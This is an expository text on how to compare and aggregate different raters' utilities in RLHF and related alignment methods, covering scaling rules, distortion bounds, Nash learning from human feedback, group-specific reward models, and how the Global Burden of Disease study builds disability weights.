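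Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, argues that we can compare different people's utilities. He starts with someone deciding which friend would most enjoy a spare ticket to a Mozart concert. He proposes that a person's utility depends on their circumstances and on psychological characteristics, such as upbringing and experience, according to laws that are the same for everyone. We know those laws poorly and will make mistakes, especially about people from other cultures, but a comparison can be meaningful even when it is mistaken. He concedes that some cases may be hopeless, such as judging how much other people really enjoy an esoteric form of abstract art.

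Arrow and the philosopher John Rawls had a different objection, which Harsanyi rejected. They argued that utilities inferred from lotteries reflect people's attitudes to gambling, which have no moral significance. Two raters who care equally about a correct answer might accept different risks of a wrong one, and the lottery method would then give them different utilities.

### Which comparisons each rule needs

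Amartya Sen turned the dispute into a classification in *On Weights and Measures* (1977), which treats conditions on social choice as restrictions on the information a rule may use. The table follows Roberts's account of the results. Each rule in the table must work for any set of scores, respect unanimous preferences, have no dictator and rank two responses using only the scores for those two.

| What we can compare | Changes to a score $s$ that preserve its meaning | Rules that remain |
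|---|---|---|
| Each rater's own order | Any increasing change, different for each rater | None |
| Gaps within one rater's scores | $a_i s+b_i$ | None |
| Gaps between raters | $a s+b_i$ | Weighted sums, or the plain sum if all raters count alike |
| Levels between raters | The same increasing change for everyone | Rules that look at one rater's level, such as that of the worst off (maximin) |
| Gaps and levels between raters | $a s+b$ | Sums, maximin and some compromises |

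(The fourth row leads to maximin specifically if the rule treats raters alike and never gives less weight to someone who is worse off.)

Even the last row is restrictive. Suppose a developer considers scores of 8 and 14 for two raters exactly as good as 10 and 10, because the extra points make up for the inequality. Halving or doubling every distance from 10 is a permissible change, so 9 and 12 must also be as good as 10 and 10, and so must 6 and 18. The developer therefore can't accept small inequalities but object more strongly as they grow.

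Knowing which raters care more also isn't enough to determine which response has the higher total. Suppose Ana gains more from choosing A over B than Ben loses, and Ben loses more than a third rater, Cara, does. If Ana gains 5 points, the total favors A when Ben and Cara lose 2 and 1, but B when they lose 4 and 3. A developer could narrow the possibilities by asking how these gaps compare with gaps between other responses, and with enough responses could build a common scale.

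Roberts also gives an argument for Borda's rule. Suppose we want to maximize total utility but know only how each person ranks the options. We then have no reason to expect one step in a ranking to be larger than another, so our best guess is to count every step as one unit. Adding up the steps gives the Borda score. This partly justifies what a Bradley–Terry fit does when raters disagree. But the guess is poor when we know something about the steps. For example, a step from a response to a copy with a typo is probably smaller than a step to a different answer.

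A rough idea of how raters' units compare can be enough to weigh gains against losses. *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability* (Sen, 1970) studies cases between full comparability and none. Its best-known example is that Nero's gain from burning Rome was surely smaller than the other Romans' combined loss. Similarly, in the Pell Grant example, 70% of users gained 1 point each when the grant was left out, and the other 30% lost 5 points each. Even if each point is worth twice as much to the users who gain, the average gain across all users is 1.4 and the average loss is 1.5. Leaving out the grant is therefore worse as long as the units differ by no more than a factor of two.

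### The comparison that RLHF already makes

Developers who fit one Bradley–Terry model to everyone's choices have already set the raters' units equal. Let $g_i$ be how much better A is than B for rater $i$, and let $s_i$ be the spread of that rater's noise. The rater chooses A with probability

$$P_i(A\succ B)=\sigma(g_i/s_i)$$

A rater's choices reveal only the ratio $g_i/s_i$, the strength of the preference divided by the spread of the noise. Doubling both leaves the ratio unchanged, so no number of repeated choices can distinguish a strong preference from low noise. A shared model gives every rater the same $s_i$. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) makes this assumption explicit, giving users different utilities but using a single parameter for how consistently they all choose. The same issue arises in DPO, which trains without a separate reward model. *Disentangling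 Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) separates DPO's $\beta$ into the weight of the penalty and the spread of annotators' noise, so using one $\beta$ for everyone also assumes one spread.

Suppose Ana chooses A 90% of the time and Ben chooses B 75% of the time. With equal noise, their preferences are worth 2.20 and 1.10 points, so A is better overall. If Ben's noise is three times as wide as Ana's, his preference is worth 3.30 of her points and B is better. (The pooled fit wouldn't add up their points correctly even with equal noise, because it underweights decisive raters.)

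The idea of using consistency as a common unit goes back at least to 1881, when the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed treating the smallest noticeable increase in pleasure as equal for everyone. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2016) develops this into a rule that divides each person's utility by the smallest difference that person notices. Psychologists commonly define a noticeable difference as one that people detect 75% of the time, which in a Bradley–Terry model is a gap of 1.10 points for every rater.

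Argenziano and Gilboa defend Edgeworth's idea with the example of a parking space. Jim uses a wheelchair and Bob can walk. Having to climb two steps makes a large difference to Jim and a barely noticeable one to Bob, so most people would give Jim the space by the door. They also derive Edgeworth's weights from a condition on how social preferences respond to individual ones. But they claim only that noticeable differences make comparisons between people meaningful, not that anyone has to use them. Ng also uses Edgeworth's idea to defend such comparisons in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*.

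The method is reasonable when raters know the subject equally well, read with equal care and find the difference equally easy to see. If Ana still chooses more consistently than Ben, a plausible explanation is that her preference is stronger.

When those conditions fail, the method treats a rater's certainty as a measure of how much the rater cares. A copy editor who almost always notices a misplaced comma will seem to care more than a patient who badly wants the correct drug dose but only half understands the topic.

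Estimating a separate noise level for each rater wouldn't solve this, since only the ratio of scale to noise is observable. Pairwise choices may not even be enough to tell what kinds of rater there are. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that identifying hidden types of rater requires rankings of at least three responses.

### Equal ranges, spreads and budgets

Developers can instead collect scores and rescale them. Suppose Ana and Ben each score six responses from 0 to 10, and the developer has to choose between A and B:

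- Ana gives A 6, B 4 and the other four 0, 5, 5 and 10.
- Ben gives A 6, B 8 and the other four 0, 0, 0 and 8.

Ana prefers A by 2 points and Ben prefers B by 2 points, so the raw totals tie. Rescaling breaks the tie, but the winner depends on the method:

| What every rater gets | Ana's lead for A | Ben's lead for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same range (0 to 1) | 0.20 | 0.25 | B |
| The same spread (standard deviation of 1) | 0.68 | 0.54 | A |
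| The same budget (100 points in total) | 6.7 | 9.1 | B |

**Range.** Relative utilitarianism gives everyone's utilities the same range before adding them up. Argenziano and Gilboa cite Dhillon and Mertens (1999) on this approach. Each rater's best and worst responses are one unit apart, so nobody can gain influence by using bigger numbers. Raters who see little difference between the responses gain influence because their small preferences expand to fill the range, while raters with one extreme opinion lose influence over everything else. For example, Ana's scores of 0 and 10 widen her range. Without those two responses, her lead for A would rise from 0.20 to 1 and A would win, even though nobody had changed their mind about A or B.

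Gölz and colleagues avoid part of this problem by assuming only that utilities lie between 0 and 1. A user who cares little can then have utilities that cover only a small part of that range.

**Spread.** Dividing by the standard deviation favors raters like Ana, who put most responses near the middle, over raters like Ben, who often use both ends of the scale. Whitfill and Slocum used this method to combine their labelers' payments. Developers also use it to combine reward models for different goals or groups, usually after subtracting the mean. *MPO* (2025) notes that this normalization matters most for maximin rules. Without it, if one group's scores run from −10 to −5 and another's from 0 to 5, the first group always looks worse off, and the rule ignores the second.

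*DARC* (2026) rescales the scores from several reward models separately for each prompt before combining them. This gives the models' scores equal spread on each prompt, but, like GRPO, it removes any information about which prompts matter more.

**Budget.** A fixed number of points favors raters who like only a few responses. Ben gives nothing to half the responses, so he has more points for each one he likes than Ana, who spreads hers over five responses. The budget can also be money, as in Whitfill and Slocum's study, where labelers named payments out of a fixed total. If people use their own money instead, richer people gain influence because each dollar is a smaller sacrifice for them. Argenziano and Gilboa say markets follow this principle, which they call "one dollar one vote".

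How we scale each person's priorities can change how much influence they have when we pool them with other people's. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) represents a person's priorities as a list of weights, and scales each list to have either a sum of 1 or a Euclidean length of 1. Either scaling preserves one person's relative priorities, but the choice can change the result when we add several people's weights. Suppose one person cares only about the first of two goals and another cares about both equally. The combined weights favor the first goal by 3 to 1 if each list sums to 1, but by about 2.4 to 1 if each has a length of 1, because the second person's weights are larger under that scaling.

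All three methods use responses other than A and B to set a rater's unit, so they violate Arrow's independence condition. That may be worth accepting. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, call richer information about well-being the most promising way around Arrow's theorem. But rescaling assumes that everyone's range, spread or total is equally valuable, so it doesn't measure how strongly people feel.

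### Avoiding a common unit

Multiplying raters' utilities instead of adding them removes the need for a common unit. Suppose Ana's utilities for A and B are 4 and 2, and Ben's are 1 and 3. The products are 4 and 6, so B wins. Doubling Ben's utilities doubles both products, so B still wins. But adding 5 to Ben's utilities makes the products 24 and 16, so A wins. This rule, called Nash welfare, therefore needs a meaningful zero for each rater.

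*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) compared the Nash rule with a plain sum in a small simulation, where a policy built a statement in four steps with three choices at each. The researchers checked whether any group of agents could do better by rejecting the policy. No group could improve on the Nash policy, however polarized the agents were, but the policy that maximized the sum became easy to reject as polarization grew.

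*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) scores a policy for each person by the share of all possible policies that the person likes less. If Ana prefers a policy to 80% of the alternatives, its score for her is 0.8. Changing the unit or zero of her scale doesn't change that score, so the method doesn't require people's scales to share either one.

There are infinitely many policies, so the method measures volumes instead of counting policies. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each situation. The points for all possible policies fill a many-sided solid. A person's average reward from a policy is a weighted sum of its coordinates, so a flat cut through that policy's point can separate the policies the person likes less from the ones they like more. The policy's percentile for that person is the share of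 the solid's volume on the less-liked side.

A developer can then apply a voting rule to the percentiles. Borda's rule picks the policy with the highest total. The max-quantile rule picks the policy whose lowest percentile is highest, and Alamdari and colleagues prove that this percentile is at least $1/e$, or about 37%, however many people there are and whatever they want. Their proof uses the solid's center of gravity. Any flat cut through that point leaves at least $1/e$ of the volume on each side, so everyone prefers the policy at the center to at least that share of the others. The max-quantile rule often achieves a much higher minimum because it takes people's preferences into account, while the center doesn't depend on them.

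In a simulation, Alamdari and colleagues had a policy decide which of five warehouses to inspect. Five agents each cared about a different warehouse, and the researchers multiplied each agent's penalties by a random factor. They measured inequality between the agents' outcomes with the Gini index, which is 0 when all outcomes are equal:

| Rule | Gini index |
|---|---|
| Sum of rewards | 0.44 |
| Maximin | 0.29 |
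| Borda | 0.02 |
| Max-quantile | 0.02 |

The sum and maximin did badly because they don't correct for the arbitrary factors. But the researchers rescaled every agent's outcomes to the same range before measuring inequality. This ignored the factors, which would have been a mistake if they had reflected how much each agent cared.

The Pell Grant example shows that the method ignores how much each user stands to gain or lose. With only two responses, a policy is just the probability $p$ of leaving out the grant. Its percentile is $p$ for the 70% of users who prefer to leave it out and $1-p$ for the rest. Borda's rule sets $p$ to 1, so the majority wins however much the minority loses. The max-quantile rule sets $p$ to one half, which gives everyone the 50th percentile regardless of the stakes.

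The method also takes a lot of computation. The simulation had only 243 situations and six actions, but the researchers had to sample 500,000 random policies for each run, which took up to two hours with 20 parallel processes. For some voting rules, finding the best policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. Alamdari and colleagues write that going beyond thousands of agents, situations and actions will require better algorithms. By comparison, a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) can write about $10^{470}$ different 100-token responses.

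Nearly all of those responses are gibberish, so any sensible policy would be close to the 100th percentile for everybody. Comparing it only with policies that a language model might plausibly follow would give more useful percentiles. But the developer would have to choose those policies, and the choice could change which policy wins.

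## How much do raters lose on average, and can other pooling rules do better?

In the Pell Grant example, pooling ranked the wrong response first. Gölz and colleagues use a quantity called distortion to measure how much average utility people can lose from such mistakes. They divide the average utility of the best policy, which a developer could choose only by knowing everyone's utilities, by the average utility of the policy that a pooling rule selects. If these averages are 0.6 and 0.3, the ratio is 2. A rule's distortion is the largest ratio it can produce in any population, so a rule with a distortion of 2 always delivers at least half of the best possible average utility.

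They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, a choice of range that itself affects how much each person counts. Each person also follows a personal Bradley–Terry model, choosing response $x$ over $y$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(\beta\,(u(x)-u(y))\big)$$

Here $u$ is that person's utility, and $\beta$ measures how consistently people choose. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty weight in the RLHF objective.) Someone who gives two responses utilities of 1 and 0 picks the better one 73% of the time if $\beta=1$ and 99.3% if $\beta=5$. The analysis covers one prompt at a time and assumes the developer has unlimited comparisons, so any loss comes from the pooling, not a shortage of data.

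Distortion is a ratio, so it requires utilities with a meaningful zero as well as a common unit. Adding 1 to everyone's utilities would change averages of 0.6 and 0.3 to 1.6 and 1.3, and the ratio would fall from 2 to 1.23. So the bounds are hard to apply unless we can say what a utility of zero means.

### Why unlimited comparisons don't reveal the average

Average utility would be easy to estimate if the probability of choosing a response rose linearly with its utility. In an example from Gölz and colleagues, each person's utilities add up to 1, and each person votes for a response with a probability equal to its utility. The vote count then estimates each response's total utility, however much the voters differ.

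Pairwise choices follow a curve instead. With $\beta=5$, a utility gap of 0.1 raises the chance of choosing the better response from 50% to 62%. A gap of 1, ten times as large, raises it from 50% to 99%, which is only about four times the increase. Relative to its size, the weaker preference therefore affects the win rate about two and a half times as much as the stronger one. Halpern and colleagues explain that whenever the link function is not a straight line, two populations can have the same win rates but different average utilities.

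As an extreme case, suppose 19.9% of people give response A a utility of 1 and every other response 0, while the other 80.1% give A a utility of 0 and every other response 0.1. With $\beta=5$, the minority chooses A over any rival 99.3% of the time and the majority chooses it 37.8% of the time, so A wins half of its comparisons. The other responses also split evenly against each other. A has an average utility of 0.199 and the others have 0.080, but the data would look the same if any other response were in A's place. With hundreds of responses, a developer has almost no chance of guessing which one is best, and will almost always pick one whose average utility is lower by a factor of about 2.5.

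Making the majority's preference weaker, and the minority smaller to match, brings the ratio closer to a limit. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person provides one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta/4}{\sigma(\beta)-\tfrac12}=\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

The numerator on the left is the slope of the choice curve at a gap of zero, and the denominator is its average slope between gaps of 0 and 1. The ratio would be 1 if the curve were a straight line. The limit also applies to the sign estimator of Aouad and colleagues when it has only one comparison per person.

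| $\beta$ | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | No rule can guarantee less than | RLHF without a limit on movement guarantees at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The guarantee is better when people choose less consistently, because the curve is then closer to a straight line, but a developer needs more comparisons to measure the win rates. If people always choose the better response, their choices don't show how much better it is, and the bound grows without limit. Gölz and colleagues suggest 1% as a plausible chance of choosing the worst possible response over the best, which gives a $\beta$ of about 4.6 and a bound of 2.34.

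### How much RLHF can lose

If nothing holds the policy near its starting point, RLHF puts all its probability on the response with the highest Borda score. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is then at most the square of the general limit, as in the last column of the table. With three or more responses, RLHF's guarantee is always worse than the general limit, and when $\beta$ is large, its worst-case distortion is somewhere between about $\beta$ and the square of that limit.

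These results also apply to leaderboards such as Arena, which fits a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes. The top-ranked model could give users about $\beta$ times less utility, on average, than another model on the list. Arena also compares new and highly ranked models more often than others. Gölz and colleagues find no limit on the loss for some ways of choosing which pairs to compare.

RLHF can do much worse when the policy has to stay close to the starting model. Gölz and colleagues enforce this with a cap on the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of a penalty, and prove that the two versions are equivalent. Under a cap, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with $\beta$.

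Here is a numerical version of their example, with $\beta=5$:

| | Utility for 97% of people | Utility for 3% of people | Average utility | Win rate against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.194 | 3.2% |
| Response B | 0 | 1 | 0.030 | 3.6% |
| Response C | 1 | 0 | 0.970 | – |

About 71% of people prefer A to B. But suppose C appears in the comparison data a thousand times as often as A or B. The fitted scores then depend almost entirely on how A and B do against C, so B scores higher than A.

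This is harmful when the policy can't switch to C, which has by far the highest score. Suppose the starting model gives A and B half the probability each and C only $10^{-50}$. A cap of $\log 2$ lets the policy move from an even split to almost all A or almost all B, but not make C likely enough to matter. RLHF moves nearly all the probability to B, although A is 6.5 times as good on average. In a similar example with $\beta=10$, A is 500 times as good as B.

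### When the data match the starting model

The example depends on C dominating the comparisons even though the starting model almost never produces it. Gölz and colleagues left open how RLHF performs when the compared responses come from the starting model.

Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026), in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, answer that question for a version of RLHF with clipped rewards, where the developer cuts off extreme scores before training the policy. They conclude that a mismatch between the data and the starting model causes the exponential loss. If the two match, the distortion is at most a constant times $\beta$. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, set out the conditions: both responses in each comparison are independent draws from the starting model, $\beta$ is at least 1 and the number of comparisons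 is unlimited. They also note that this result matches the best possible guarantee only up to a constant factor, so it doesn't guarantee a distortion of 2.53 at $\beta=5$.

When the data don't match the starting model, the distortion is roughly proportional to $\beta B$ in what Oko and colleagues call a representative regime. Here $B$ is an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequency in the data and its probability under the starting model. If the two never differ by more than a factor of 20, $B$ is about 3, and a factor of 400 only doubles it to 6. In the example with response C, however, $B$ is at least 115.

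The two results are compatible because Gölz and colleagues allow any mismatch and use unclipped scores, while Oko and colleagues clip the scores and give a guarantee that weakens as the mismatch grows. A developer who doesn't clip the scores can't rely on the better guarantee, even with matching data.

The lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme, which it can easily be for long responses. Suppose another language model wrote a 200-token response and gave each token a probability 1.2 times as high as the starting model would. The ratio for the whole response is $1.2^{200}$, whose logarithm is about 36. With $\beta=5$, $\beta B$ is then about 180, too large for a useful guarantee. The mismatch would be smaller if the theory treated all wordings of an answer as one response. Still, the result gives developers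 a reason to collect comparisons between responses from the model they are about to train, instead of relying on votes about other companies' models.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2024, trains the policy directly on win rates rather than on scores. The method is easiest to follow when majorities form a cycle. Suppose 20% of raters rank three responses A, B, C, 40% rank them B, C, A, and 40% rank them C, A, B. Then 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 80% prefer C to A. The Borda scores of A, B and C are 40%, 50% and 60%, so RLHF with no limit on how far the policy can move would always give C, even though most raters prefer B to C.

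Nash learning treats the choice of policy as a game between two players. Each player picks a policy, both policies answer the prompt, and a randomly chosen rater picks the better answer. A policy that always gives the same answer can be beaten, because raters prefer B to C 60% of the time, A to B 60% of the time, and C to A 80% of the time.

The solution is to mix the answers, giving A 20% of the time, B 60% and C 20%. Against an opponent who always gives C, this policy wins

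$$0.2\times 20\%+0.6\times 60\%+0.2\times 50\%=50\%$$

of the time, counting C against itself as a tie. It also wins exactly half the time against A and against B, so no policy can beat it on average. B gets the largest share because the only response that beats it, A, loses heavily to C.

A mixture that no other policy beats on average is called a maximal lottery, which the mathematician Peter Fishburn developed for elections in 1984. If one response beats every other by majority, the lottery always selects it. So response A still wins in the earlier example where the developer adds a copy of B with a typing error. Exact copies never affect the outcome, but Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies can change the lottery, however close they are.

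A language model has too many possible responses to put their win rates in a table, so developers train a model to predict which of two responses raters prefer. The policy then learns by competing with versions of itself. If the game penalizes each player for moving away from the starting model, it has exactly one solution.

### Why Nash learning reaches the best possible guarantee

The proof approximates the choice curve with straight lines. For any utilities between 0 and 1,

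$$P(x\succ y)-\tfrac12\;\le\;\tfrac{\beta}{4}\,U(x)-\big(\sigma(\beta)-\tfrac12\big)\,U(y)$$

where $U$ is average utility and $P(x\succ y)$ is the share of comparisons with $y$ that $x$ wins. This holds because the curve's slope is never more than $\beta/4$, and because its average slope from zero to any gap up to 1 is at least $\sigma(\beta)-\tfrac12$.

Let $x$ come from the Nash policy and $y$ from the policy with the highest average utility. The Nash policy wins at least half the time against every allowed policy, so the left-hand side is at least zero. With $\beta=5$, this gives

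$$0\le 1.25\,U(\text{Nash})-0.493\,U(\text{best})$$

The best policy is therefore at most 1.25/0.493 = 2.53 times as good, and no rule can guarantee a smaller ratio. The proof for RLHF has to use the straight-line approximation twice, because a high Borda score guarantees only that a policy does well against the average rival, so RLHF's upper bound is the square of the Nash bound.

The guarantee doesn't depend on how often each pair appears in the data, as long as every pair appears sometimes. It also holds under any cap on movement, because the same cap applies to both players and to the benchmark policy.

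### What Nash learning gives up

Nash learning doesn't produce a score for each response, so a developer can't use it to filter a dataset with a cutoff. Picking the best of several responses also becomes difficult when each one loses to another. In such a cycle, the policy has to answer at random, so two people who ask the same question may get different answers.

The guarantee covers only the worst case, and a factor of 2.53 still allows serious mistakes. In the Pell Grant example, let a gain of 1 point be 0.2 units of utility and a loss of 5 points be 1 unit. With $\beta=5$, the response without the grant wins 51.4% of comparisons, as before. Nash learning without a cap picks that response, because it always picks the majority's choice when there are only two. The average utility is then 0.14, compared with 0.30 for mentioning the grant. Nash learning therefore loses more than half of the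 possible utility, which its guarantee allows.

### Estimating a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning alongside their work on Borda scores. It estimates a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single score. The distribution should be wide for a response that half the raters love and half hate, and narrow for one that everybody finds acceptable. The developer can then train on a low percentile of the distribution, which penalizes responses that some people strongly dislike.

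Anonymous comparisons contain some information about this spread. A divisive response wins about half the time against good and bad rivals alike, while the win rate of an ordinary response depends much more on the rival. But careless ratings produce the same pattern, so a wide distribution may reflect noise instead of disagreement. With one comparison per person, the method is also still subject to the general limit on distortion. Siththaranjan and colleagues report that their method made a chatbot less vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safety training.

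### Separate reward models for groups

A developer who knows which group each rater belongs to can fit a separate reward model for each group. In the Pell Grant example, this would show how much each group gains or loses. If a point means the same in both groups, the developer can also calculate the average change.

In 2024, Chakraborty and colleagues proposed that the policy should maximize the reward of the worst-off group, and they tested this by training language models. This objective protects small groups, but it requires the groups' rewards to be comparable in level as well as in units. If developers don't know the groups in advance, they need several judgments from each rater to infer them. Disagreement within a group still causes the usual pooling problems.

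A related method minimizes the largest training loss of any group. Brodkey and colleagues object that a group whose loss is below the maximum may still be far from the best result it could have. They extend Nash learning so that one policy can respond differently to members of different groups, which may overlap. They prove that each group's distortion, compared with the best single policy for that group, approaches the same optimal limit as the data grow. If nearly all members of a group share a favorite response that the policy is allowed to give, the group's distortion approaches 1. The number of comparisons needed rises slowly with the number of groups but is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share of the population. The developer also has to know which groups each user belongs to when the model is in use.

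Brodkey and colleagues tested the group method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, treating the ratings as utilities and simulating one comparison per person as training data. They measured distortion for six groups, including the whole population and groups defined by age and coffee expertise. The distortion of the worst-served group averaged 1.08 with the group method, 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning and 1.12 when coffees were served at random. Training a policy for the whole population therefore left the worst-served group with higher distortion, on average, than choosing at random. In a similar test with AI-generated ratings of six answers to a question about the sky, the averages were 1.07 with the group method, 1.36 with ordinary Nash learning and 1.74 with random choice. Both tests were simulations with at most six options, and the researchers did not train a language model.

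Reward models can also represent disagreement without naming any groups. Halpern and colleagues describe fitting a small collection of reward functions so that the share of functions preferring each response matches the share of raters who do. For the cycle in the Nash example, three functions with weights of 20%, 40% and 40% would reproduce every win rate.

### Asking each rater for more

Developers can also get around the limit on distortion by asking raters different questions. In the earlier population, a small group loves response A and everyone else slightly prefers the alternatives, so A's average utility is 2.5 times that of the alternatives. In a mirror-image population, 19.9% of people give A a utility of 0 and every other response 1, while the rest give A 0.1 and every other response 0. The alternatives then have 2.5 times A's average utility. The table shows how often people would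 choose A with $\beta=5$, if each person's choices are independent and the Bradley–Terry model extends to choices among three responses.

| People choose A | A small group loves A | A small group hates A | Everyone is indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a single comparison | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| In both of two comparisons | 31.0% | 31.0% | 25.0% |
| In all of three comparisons | 23.8% | 19.3% | 12.5% |
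| As the best of three responses | 38.3% | 36.3% | 33.3% |

Two comparisons per person are enough to show that A is divisive, but not whether the strong feelings are for or against it. A third comparison shows which, and so does asking people to pick the best of three.

Under stronger assumptions, two comparisons per rater can be enough to reveal the whole mix of preferences in the population. Halpern and colleagues summarize two papers that show this when a person's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features and some further conditions hold. A developer could then optimize for average utility, the worst-off group or any other social objective. Another paper reaches a similar result for best-of-three questions in a different model. These results are proofs about idealized raters, so they don't show how well the methods work on real judgments.

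Using repeated comparisons mainly requires the dataset to record which judgments came from the same person. This may take little extra work, since raters usually judge many pairs anyway. Best-of-three questions require raters to read another response, and the differences they reveal can be small. About 2,400 people would have to answer for the difference between 38.3% and 36.3% to be twice its standard error. With three comparisons each, about 360 people would be enough to distinguish 23.8% from 19.3%. Rankings like those for InstructGPT already show which choices came from the same person, but splitting them into separate pairs discards that information.

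Response times could make even a single comparison per person more informative. If people decide faster when they care more, most quick choices would favor A in the population where a small group loves it, and most would go against A in the mirror-image population. A developer would only have to record the times and correct them for differences between raters and prompts. The evidence comes from a proof by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues and simulations by Kaufmann and colleagues. It does not include language models trained on actual response times.

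## How do disability weights give public comparisons a fixed scale?

Health researchers turned people's judgments into a social scale long before AI developers did. The Global Burden of Disease (GBD) study is an international project that estimates how much health people lose to each disease and injury. It gives every illness a disability weight between 0 (no loss of health) and 1 (a loss equivalent to death).

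With disability weights, researchers can add years lived with illness to years lost through early death. If a condition has a weight of 0.1, then 20 people who live with it for ten years lose 20 years of healthy life between them, the same as one person who dies 20 years early. Researchers call each lost year of healthy life a disability-adjusted life year (DALY).

Unlike the scores in RLHF, disability weights need a fixed zero as well as a fixed unit. Adding 0.05 to every weight would make the burden of a condition with a weight of 0.005 eleven times as large, but would hardly change the burden of a severe one.

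A condition's entire estimated burden can depend on the weights. Santomauro, Erskine and colleagues (2025), in *The global epidemiology and health burden of the autism spectrum*, estimated that 61.8 million people were autistic in 2021. The weights they used ranged from 0.169 for autistic people without intellectual disability to 0.336 for those with profound intellectual disability, with an average of about 0.2. Multiplying the number of people by the average weight gives about 12 million DALYs, or 11.5 million after the researchers adjusted for people with several conditions. They attributed no deaths to autism, so different weights would have changed the whole figure in proportion.

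### Which person is healthier?

A panel of ten health experts valued 483 conditions for the first large set of weights in 1996, according to *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments* (2020). Critics objected that so few experts had so much influence, and the project later turned to the general public.

In *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury* (2012), Salomon, Vos and colleagues surveyed 13,902 people in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, mostly face to face, and another 16,328 online. Each question described two people in plain language and asked which was healthier. For example, one might have constant back pain and the other might be unable to hear. The researchers used the resulting 379,492 comparisons to estimate weights for 220 health states.

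Probit regression on the comparisons gives each health state a score with an arbitrary zero and unit, using the same Gaussian curve as Thurstone's model. *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study* (Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues, 2015) explains that the method treats disagreement about which of two states is healthier as a sign that they are close in health.

Easy comparisons, such as migraine with a slight rash against migraine alone, can distort this method's results, just as the obvious spelling error distorts Bradley–Terry scores. But the surveys drew pairs at random from a large pool of health states, so most comparisons involved two different kinds of problem, and the few easy ones had less effect.

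### Where the unit enters

To convert the arbitrary scores into weights, the researchers needed to know how bad some of the states are compared with death. One version of the online survey asked about two health programs. The first prevents 1,000 people from getting an illness that kills them quickly. The second prevents between 1,500 and 10,000 people from getting an illness that isn't fatal but causes lifelong problems. Respondents chose the program they thought would benefit the population's health more. If they split evenly when the second program prevents 4,000 cases, each case counts for a quarter of a death, and the illness has a weight of 0.25.

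The 2010 study asked these questions about only 30 health states. The researchers used the answers to find a straight line between the probit scores and the weights, after converting each weight $w$ to its log-odds:

$$\log\frac{w}{1-w}=\alpha+\beta s$$

Here $s$ is a state's score, with higher scores for worse states, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the intercept and slope of the line. Log-odds can take any value, so every score corresponds to a weight between 0 and 1.

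Take an invented state, a stiff knee that makes stairs painful. Suppose 84% of people consider it worse than a certain mild condition, and 84% consider it better than a certain severe one. Under the Gaussian curve, 84% corresponds to a gap of 1 point. Suppose also that the survey asked about health programs for the mild and severe conditions, but not for the knee:

| State | Score from comparisons | Cases that count as much as 1,000 deaths | Weight |
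|---|---|---|---|
| Mild condition | 0 | 10,000 | 0.10 |
| Stiff knee | 1 | (not asked) | 0.25 |
| Severe condition | 2 | 2,000 | 0.50 |

The mild condition has odds of 1 to 9 and the severe one 1 to 1. The knee condition is halfway between them on the log-odds scale, at 1 to 3, which corresponds to a weight of 0.25. Four people who live with the knee condition for a year therefore lose as much health together as one person who dies a year early.

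If people had set 1,000 deaths equal to 4,000 cases of the severe condition instead of 2,000, that condition's weight would be 0.25 and the knee's would fall to 0.16, even though nobody had changed their mind about which person was healthier. The questions about death set both the unit and the zero.

The weights also depend on the shape of the line. A straight line through the weights themselves, rather than their log-odds, would put the knee at 0.30 and give a negative weight to a condition 2 points milder than the mild one. The log-odds line gives that milder condition 0.012. Salomon and colleagues chose log-odds because earlier data suggested that disability weights follow a bell curve on that scale.

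This choice affects many of the published weights. The questions offered at most ten cases of illness for each death, so they can't directly locate a weight below 0.1, but 46% of the 2010 weights are below 0.1. Mild anemia, for example, has a weight of 0.005, which makes 200 cases equivalent to one death. That figure comes from extending the line beyond any trade that respondents considered.

In the last step, the researchers allowed for differences between surveys. They drew many random values around each state's position on the log-odds scale, converted them to weights and averaged them. If the spread were 0.5, this would raise the knee's weight slightly, to 0.26.

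### Three ways to compare illness with death

The question about health programs is a form of person trade-off. Health economists also use two methods that ask people about their own lives. In a time trade-off, people choose between living ten years with a condition and living fewer years in full health. In a standard gamble, they choose between living with the condition and having a treatment that will either restore them to full health or kill them.

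| Method | Answer that gives a weight of 0.25 | What else can change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Person trade-off | Preventing 4,000 cases is as good as preventing 1,000 deaths | Views about fairness and saving lives |
| Time trade-off | 7.5 healthy years are as good as 10 years with the condition | Caring less about later years |
| Standard gamble | A 25% risk of death is just acceptable for a cure | Attitudes to risk |

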